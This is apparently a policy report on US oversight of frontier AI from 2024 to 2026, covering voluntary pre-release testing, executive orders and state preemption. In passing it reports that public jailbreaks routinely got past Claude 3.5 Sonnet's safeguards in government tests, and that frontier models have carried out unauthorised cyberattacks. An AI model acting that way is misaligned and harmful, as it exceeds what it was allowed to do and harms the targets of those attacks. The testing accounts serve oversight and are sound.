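The administration kept testing voluntary. On August 29, 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

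The two institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on October 22, 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. They tested both models' skills in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as Sonnet's safeguards.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers gave it a task and a set of software tools, and the model proposed a command. Their software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output to the model, which then proposed another, until it solved the task or ran out of steps. In the American cyber test of o1, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, with up to 100 messages per attempt. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once.

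The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The comparison columns give the best score by any other model in the same evaluation.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
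| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these differences are too small to support firm conclusions. On the 40 public cyber challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. o1 showed the clearest gain, solving 18, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models solved.

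Scores on the British apprentice-level tasks shifted between exercises. No model scored above 36% when the institutes tested Sonnet, but one of the same models reached 46% when they tested o1, so changes in method or chance moved its score by at least ten percentage points. The institutes' accounts of o1's own score also conflict. NIST's overview reports 36%, well behind the best comparison model, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reports 46%, level with the best.

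The American institute tested Sonnet's knowledge of biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Alone, Sonnet scored well below human experts in most categories. With access to bioinformatics software, it outscored them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Those questions test useful laboratory knowledge, but a good score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

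The safeguard results were the most worrying. Publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked against Sonnet in most of the American tests, and the British testers could also routinely circumvent its safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* described "significant shortcomings" in the biology and safeguard results. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems, and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse.

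Both companies received the findings before release. Neither of NIST's accounts mentions a delay or a change to a model as a result, so the tests' effect is unclear. NIST published its overview of Sonnet four weeks after the release and its overview of o1 after 13 days. OpenAI's safety report, the *o1 System Card* (2024), mentions the institutes' tests but leaves out the results.

In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warned readers not to take the results as an indication that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had limited time and money, and expected users to discover techniques that they had missed. The version of o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. A regulator with the power to block a release would have needed more time, a nearly final model and a standard for passing.

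### The national security memorandum

Two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet, Biden gave the institute a larger role. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued on October 24, made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. The Commerce Department was to build a lasting capacity for unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act autonomously. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields.

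Much of the memorandum was about staying ahead of other countries. Biden told agencies to help AI experts obtain visas, speed up approvals for data centres and their power supply, and protect American developers from foreign spies. Lael Brainard, his national economic adviser, said in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be "vital for our national security". The memorandum presented testing as part of that effort, on the theory that the United States had led in earlier technologies partly by developing the standards and tests that made people willing to adopt them. This is the closest the administration came to explaining why it preferred testing. It saw testing as a way to support American companies as well as restrain them, and it would have been harder to argue the same for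 a licence.

### Revocation and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A further order that month, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, required officials to review all policies, rules and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting scheme, but the Defense Production Act didn't change, so a later president could try to use it for the same purpose.

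The October memorandum may have outlasted the order. The AGORA database lists the memorandum (*National Security Memorandum on AI*) as enacted and the order (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*) as defunct, but a database entry is weak evidence of whether agencies still follow the memorandum.

The testing programme continued under the Trump administration at the renamed institute, CAISI. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that US and UK government testers examined its defences against jailbreaks before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings helped the company strengthen those defences. According to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models,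 and had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

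## The case for light-touch regulation, from the first Trump administration to March 2026

Trump favoured light regulation of AI in his first term. In February 2019 he signed an order on American leadership in AI, which told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' rules and spending, to write guidance for regulators. The final guidance, issued in November 2020, told agencies to weigh costs and benefits before regulating AI and to consider pilot programmes and voluntary standards instead. It also warned against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to such a high standard that the public lost its benefits. The guidance placed no duties on companies. It came out two years before ChatGPT, and OMB had much narrower software in mind than today's frontier models.

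### The argument for waiting

Supporters of light-touch rules start from the harm done by delay. Regulators are blamed for approving a dangerous product, but few people notice when a useful one never reaches the market. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts the precautionary principle with "permissionless innovation", in which a company may try something new without first proving it safe. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that the main obstacle to AI's benefits is slow adoption, especially in large organisations. It gives health care as an example and blames distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The lack of standards complicates the case for light-touch rules, since it suggests that some standards would speed up adoption.

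Supporters also think existing law covers most harms. A bank that refuses loans because of applicants' race, for example, breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to rely on existing regulators with industry expertise and not to create a new rulemaking body for AI.

This works well for a medical device or a lending program, but less well for a frontier model, which doesn't belong to any one industry. No existing regulator is generally responsible for checking whether developers can protect their model weights from theft or keep their models under control. In 2026 it became harder to argue, as supporters often have, that such dangers are speculative. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier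 models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Early rules can also go out of date quickly, as the compute threshold in Biden's order began to do once developers could improve models after training. The same threshold would have been harder to correct in a statute than in an order. Supporters of light-touch regulation therefore want lawmakers to wait until they understand the technology they are regulating. The risk is that Congress waits until after a disaster and then has less time to consider the rules it writes.

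At the Paris AI Summit, Vice President JD Vance argued that when a dominant firm asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it would benefit the public or the firm (lmmx, 2025). He said that some small firms had blocked European users to avoid the cost of complying with the European Union's privacy law. Altman's 2023 call for licensing fits Vance's description. But three months after Vance spoke, Altman opposed government approval of new models. Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the speech's shift away from safety. Large companies lobby both for and against regulation, so their support is a poor guide to whether a rule is needed.

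Differing state laws make the burden worse. Suppose complying with one state's AI law costs $100,000 a year, and 20 states pass different ones. A start-up with a budget of $5 million would spend 40 percent of it on compliance, while a company with a budget of $50 billion would spend 0.004 percent. If the 20 laws were identical, the start-up could prepare one set of documents and pay far less. The argument therefore supports a single national standard, which could be strict or lenient.

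### An order and a speech

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He had revoked Biden's policy three days earlier in Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code note on Counsel Stack, though he later wrote that he had done so under Order 14179.

Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any action under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. Until they finished, agencies were to grant all the exemptions they could. OMB had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. The order bound officials but didn't change any statute, and a private company would benefit only if an agency had a rule to withdraw.

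"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, in a passage that R Street quotes. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and told foreign governments that the United States would not accept tighter rules on its technology companies.

The speech had no legal effect, but Vance used it to tell agencies and allies what to expect. He didn't reject every control. He said some safety concerns remained and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse.

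### The Senate rejects a moratorium

Republicans in Congress then tried to limit state AI laws through Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", a large budget measure. The provision would have barred state and local governments from regulating AI for ten years if they took money from a fund for AI infrastructure, according to IPWatchdog's *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome* (2025). The link to federal money made the provision easier to include in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority.

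On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Engadget, *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*). Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later, and the states kept their powers. According to *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (Kim and O'Brien, 2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in defeating the moratorium.

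The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Once the provision was sure to fail, its supporters had little reason to vote for it, and even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it. The vote still showed that Republican leaders couldn't count on their own members to override state laws without offering a national standard in return.

### The Action Plan and the testing it kept

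The White House's Action Plan, published on July 23, again proposed using federal money to influence state AI rules. It told agencies with discretionary AI funds to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. But it also said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", without defining which laws were prudent.

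OMB was to work with agencies to find and repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hindered AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks, was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The FTC was to review investigations begun under Biden and, where appropriate, try to change past orders that unduly burdened AI. The FTC review could have helped companies fastest because the agency can drop an investigation without new legislation.

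The AI Action Plan was a list of recommendations. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a LawAI commentary, Bullock (2025) wrote that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* called the deregulatory work "only a first step".

The administration nevertheless kept much of the government's interest in testing. The plan has sections on building up AI evaluation, responding to AI incidents, and research into interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) and control. Another calls for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. Bullock welcomed the plan's warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The plan also gave CAISI the new task of testing Chinese models for censorship and agreement with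 the Communist Party's positions.

Supporters of light-touch regulation can accept this work because a voluntary test doesn't make a company wait. The plan applied the same principle to open-weight models, leaving the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". It cited as a benefit that start-ups and researchers can adapt such models without depending on a large provider.

In the same month, Trump signed an order that required agencies to buy only large language models that met "unbiased AI principles", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The principles concerned truthfulness and ideological neutrality and did not address cyberattacks or weapons.

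### The December order against state laws

Another attempt to override state laws, this time through the annual defence bill, also failed in 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026) recounts. On December 11 Trump tried to act without Congress. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14365, gave officials these tasks:

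| Official | Deadline | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy |
| Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state laws |
| Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | Make states with those laws ineligible for some federal broadband money |
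| FTC chair | March 11, 2026 | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs |
| FCC chair | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | Start considering a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules |
| Agencies that give grants | None | Decide whether they may withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws |

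The broadband penalty covered only "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks. For other grants, a state could keep an AI law on its books if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Both penalties depend on what existing statutes allow, because a president can't attach whatever conditions he likes to money Congress has appropriated.

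The order didn't cancel any state law. The task force would have to persuade a court, and its main arguments have weaknesses. One argument is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce beyond a state's borders. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farmers in other states, ruling that out-of-state effects alone don't make a state law invalid.

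The argument about deception targeted laws like Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Trump said the law might force a model to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. If so, a company couldn't obey the law without deceiving its customers. But a lender could also comply by having its model ignore an applicant's zip code, which can stand in for race. The model might then give a different credit score, but it would be hard to call that score deceptive.

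Trump also asked the commerce secretary to look for state laws whose reporting requirements might violate the First Amendment. The First Amendment limits Congress too, so a ruling that a state can't make developers disclose their safety practices could also prevent Congress from requiring disclosure in a national standard.

In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected the order to face legal hurdles and called its full impact uncertain. According to Pillsbury, by June 2026 the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the Colorado law.

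Trump also asked two advisers to draft legislation that would override conflicting state laws. Their proposal had to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. Those exceptions applied only to the proposed legislation, so the task force could still challenge a child safety law in court.

### The framework of March 2026

The White House released the resulting framework on March 20, 2026. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes its recommendations as nonbinding, and the framework did not change federal or state law. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out that it was more specific than the Action Plan about what Congress should do.

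The administration did want some new duties. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages, for example by asking a parent, and include features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For frontier models, it asked Congress only to ensure that national security agencies had the technical capacity to understand them and planned for any concerns, including by consulting developers. It proposed no compulsory tests, reports or release conditions for these models.

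The White House also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening the use of AI for an activity that would be lawful without it, or penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct. Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and children, and decide where companies build data centres.

In the earlier hospital example, a state could prosecute the attacker but could not have required the company to test its model before release. The framework is less clear about whether the hospital could sue the company for negligence. States could keep negligence law because it is a general law, but a court might decide that damages for a criminal's attack penalise the developer for someone else's conduct. Congress would have to settle this in the statute, because the possibility of a large damages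 award is one of the main reasons a developer would take care when no regulator checks its work.

### Should Congress override the states?

The case for preempting state laws is strongest for rules on training frontier models. A company can show different notices to users in Colorado and Texas, but it can't sensibly train a separate model for each state. If California sets the strictest training rule, companies may follow it everywhere, even though voters in other states had no say in it. The administration also argues that AI development affects foreign policy and national security, which are federal responsibilities. Its claim that uniform rules would help the United States compete with China needs separate evidence.

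Its warnings about a patchwork of 50 regimes were mostly predictions. In March 2026, Kim and O'Brien counted four states with laws that set some AI rules across the private sector: Colorado, California, Utah and Texas. California and New York have also passed laws specifically on frontier developers, according to Pillsbury. These laws are enough to create some duplicate work, but companies that can afford to train frontier models can afford that work too. Start-ups have more reason to worry about broad laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary uses of AI.

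Democrats object mainly to what would replace the state laws. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey said the March framework lacked "strong accountability for AI companies" and would let the industry be "the Wild West". His complaint is accurate for frontier safety, since the administration would remove state power over development without imposing a federal duty on developers. Supporters reply that the framework includes protections for children and households, and that existing laws would still apply. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the FTC, called the framework an attempt "to build a larger tent".

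Some Republicans share the Democrats' concern. Hawley opposed the 2025 moratorium and argued that states should be free to protect people from AI companies. Since 2023 he has also wanted injured people to be able to sue those companies, so any limit on developers' liability would conflict with his proposals. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the country wasn't taking AI's threat to jobs "seriously enough". Kim and O'Brien note that the framework also doesn't address out-of-control AI agents.

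A bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose the moratorium, and some Republican governors did the same in June. The attorneys general pointed out that states had already acted against deceptive deepfakes and AI-generated sexual images, while Congress had passed no comprehensive law. The March framework meets part of this objection by preserving general laws on fraud and child protection. But it would still stop a state from responding to a new danger in how companies develop models, even if Congress did nothing.

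One compromise is to make preemption temporary, as in a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that Pillsbury describes. The draft would create a federal framework and override certain state AI laws. States would get their powers back after a limited time unless Congress acted again, which would give both parties a reason to check whether the federal rules worked. The FRONTIER Act also has a preemption clause.

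### Disagreements among supporters

In July 2025 the administration promised to respect prudent state laws, but by March 2026 it wanted to bar states from regulating AI development at all. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supported a light-touch national law and called the state rules "confusing, contradictory, and costly".

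Blackburn also wanted a national law, but she would leave states more power. According to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, her draft, the Trump America AI Act, would override state child safety laws only where they directly conflicted with federal standards, and would let states protect minors more strongly. She also proposed repealing Section 230, which would make it easier to sue online platforms and is hard to reconcile with the White House's warning against "open-ended liability". Alston & Bird lists copyright and developers' liability as further differences from the White House.

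Copyright divides technology companies from artists and publishers, some of whom might otherwise want little regulation. The administration believes that training on copyrighted work is legal but wants the courts to decide. A trade group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed that position.

Supporters of light regulation also have to decide how far the government should influence models' output. Under the March framework, Congress would bar federal officials from coercing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons. Yet the administration's purchasing rules reward companies for meeting its own standard of neutrality. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can refuse a government contract, but a developer that depends on federal business may still feel pressure.

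After Democrats won Congress in November 2026, the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argued that Trump's veto gave both sides a reason to agree on a light-touch law. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the March framework, though they could struggle to convince their voters that it addressed all their concerns. In early December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override the states'.

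## Voluntary testing before release: the order of June 2026 and the federal testers

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI law with no testing requirement for frontier developers. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic withheld it from general release but gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By early May the administration was considering a federal review of such models before release.

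Mythos undercut two of the arguments for waiting. The danger no longer looked speculative, since these flaws were in software that banks, hospitals and federal agencies run. Supporters of light-touch regulation had also wanted to leave release decisions to developers, which now meant that one company was choosing who could repair their systems first. That company, Anthropic, was on bad terms with the administration. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives a more general official explanation, which is that growing AI capabilities raise new cyber and national security considerations.

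On May 5, before the June order, the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as it already did for OpenAI and Anthropic. These tests were voluntary, but an early, unsigned draft of a presidential order would have made review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, writes that some officials publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a phrase that suggested a licence.

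### The draft Trump declined to sign

The review had become voluntary by May 21, when Trump planned to sign the order. The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing, but Trump cancelled it hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" on the country's lead over China.

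The draft explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licence, so Sacks had a stronger argument in delay. White House advisers including Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whichever agency ran it, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. The draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, so a company that wanted to release a new model every quarter could always have had one under review.

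Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. BGR, a lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The first cut the review from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The second gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal role. Under the May draft, the agencies writing the rules would have consulted the director of NIST directly, but under the signed order they consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security remained in charge.

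Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order without changing it much, because Trump then signed "practically the same document". Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, by contrast, feared that officials would use an open-ended scheme to gain control over other aspects of AI, including content.

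The White House contrasted the order with what it called Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". That description fits the reports Biden made compulsory, but testing under Biden was also voluntary. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues say the new framework may continue the 2023 commitments, with the emphasis shifted to cybersecurity and national security.

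### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the agencies 60 days to design the review. Suppose the company in the hospital example wants to give its new model to a few partners on November 15 and to the public on December 15.

The agencies first need a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks. In a cyber benchmark, for example, a model might try to break into a series of test networks and be scored on how many times it succeeds. Officials also choose a threshold score, and a model that passes it can become a covered frontier model. Both the benchmark and the threshold are classified, though officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

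There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds AI tests with the government, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, the problem of memorised answers that Marcus raised in 2023. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to fail them, and the NSA may not want foreign spies to learn which hacking tasks it finds difficult. None of these reasons requires officials to hide how they chose the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public can't comment on the criteria as it could on an ordinary federal standard.

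Next, the company asks whether its unfinished model is covered. The director of the NSA decides, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on money from the developers they assess.

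A company that disagrees with the NSA's label can't use the order to challenge it in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights. This would be a serious defect in a licensing law, but it matters less here because the label by itself imposes no duty.

If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". If the partners get access on November 15, the government could get the model as early as October 16. The May draft would have allowed access from August 17, and the 14 days that some companies wanted would have started on November 1. The order requires protection for the company's secrets but leaves the terms open, and Ropes & Gray advises developers to study the terms before sharing an unreleased model.

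Suppose the testers find on November 10 that the model can shut down a hospital's network. They can tell the company and ask for changes. The order does not define what result counts as a failure, and it gives officials no power to stop the company from releasing the model on November 15.

The company and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The order is meant to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. In the example, the hospital's software supplier could use the model in November to find and fix the flaw months before the criminal attacks. This early access could do more for safety than the test itself, because it gives defenders a head start even if the testers miss something.

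Early access to a powerful model also gives a security firm a commercial advantage over firms without it, so officials who help choose partners are helping some businesses over others. The order has no criteria for choosing partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some. The White House says it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the provision could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

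The disclaimer in the last clause of section 3 provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. Lennett's reading of the disclaimer as forbidding an "FDA for AI" is therefore slightly too strong. It stops officials from citing section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't stop them from using an older statute to block a model, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models the same month.

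### What existed after the August deadline

The 60 days ended on August 1. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies went to the White House the next day to discuss it, and those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

The administration did not publish the framework. The order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, and observers had expected to see the rest. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

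The press has reported some contents of the unpublished framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who said the document defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The document does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", which leaves smaller developers unsure whether the scheme applies to them. Fortune reported that some were unhappy with the secrecy.

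The framework introduced the exclusion of open models; the order does not distinguish between open and closed ones. The exclusion fits the 2025 Action Plan, which let developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. It is hard to defend on safety grounds, because developers cannot recall an open model after release.

The AI Now Institute named six companies as participants in the new process. The table lists them alongside the five developers that Tom's Hardware listed as having testing agreements with CAISI in May.

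| Developer | CAISI agreement by May 2026 | Named in the August process |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Not named |
| Meta | Not named | Yes |
| Nvidia | Not named | Yes |

A company can take part in the process without having submitted a model. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish results or disclose who participated, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman volunteered in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and called the review "productive". The company had also given the government GPT-5.5 to test before its release, Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reported in the spring.

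The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. Another nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Despite that agreement, the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

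### Could a developer say no?

Before the framework was finished, the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This is the best evidence that the review was mandatory in practice. Officials approved the model as a licensing agency would, even though the order had disclaimed any licence. It is unclear what legal power they relied on, if any, or what OpenAI would have lost by releasing the model anyway.

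The government had already put one of OpenAI's main rivals on a Pentagon blacklist and used export controls to take that rival's models out of public use. OpenAI therefore had reason to be careful, and a developer in its position could reasonably treat a request from the same officials as an instruction.

Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for companies that stay out of the scheme, but think those companies could find it harder to win government contracts, use federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard of care, the level of caution that others expect. If the hospital sued the company for negligence, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the company had skipped a review that its largest competitors accepted.

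The leading companies have also asked for closer government involvement in some respects. Altman said working with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved, and OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI. A company may want a federal review because it lowers the risk of a disaster or a harsher law, so participation alone is weak evidence that the government pressured it.

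The GPT-5.6 delay shows that the administration could hold up at least one release without a licensing statute. Showing that every developer needed permission would require finding a company that skipped the review and suffered for it, and the scheme's secrecy would make such a case hard to find.

### A small office with three names

The security agencies lead the new process, but CAISI has tested frontier models for longer. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". By early November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST, the center's parent institute, also uses it as the title of its AI overview page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last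 updated on September 30, 2026. The center's work changed less than its name, and in May 2026 it still tested models mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

Under its agreements, developers often give the office versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets testers measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise block, which are the ones that would matter to someone who stole a copy. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which take place in classified settings. The office can keep testing a model after its release.

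The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the May agreements from its website within a week, without explanation, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal report. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments until agencies had implemented the order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

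The agencies finished the framework in August, but in November the office was still not publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. NIST announced more than 40 completed evaluations in May but gave no scores. There is therefore little to judge the office by, and the detailed results from 2024 remain the best public record of how it tests a model before release.

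Scale AI published one product of its partnership with the renamed office, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge could help make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly.

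Like the biology scores from 2024, these scores measure only knowledge. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A test that used only openly malicious requests would have missed this.

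The office is small for its job. AP puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year loan, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times the staff. A House bill would raise the American office's funding to $20 million, still about a quarter of the British figure.

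Transformer also notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, another of its models, list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that the Americans found. This may understate the American work, since companies don't have to publish everything government testers tell them. But secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the British institute has much more money and staff.

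Leadership has been unstable as well. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns four days after he became director. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but officials worried about his ties to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

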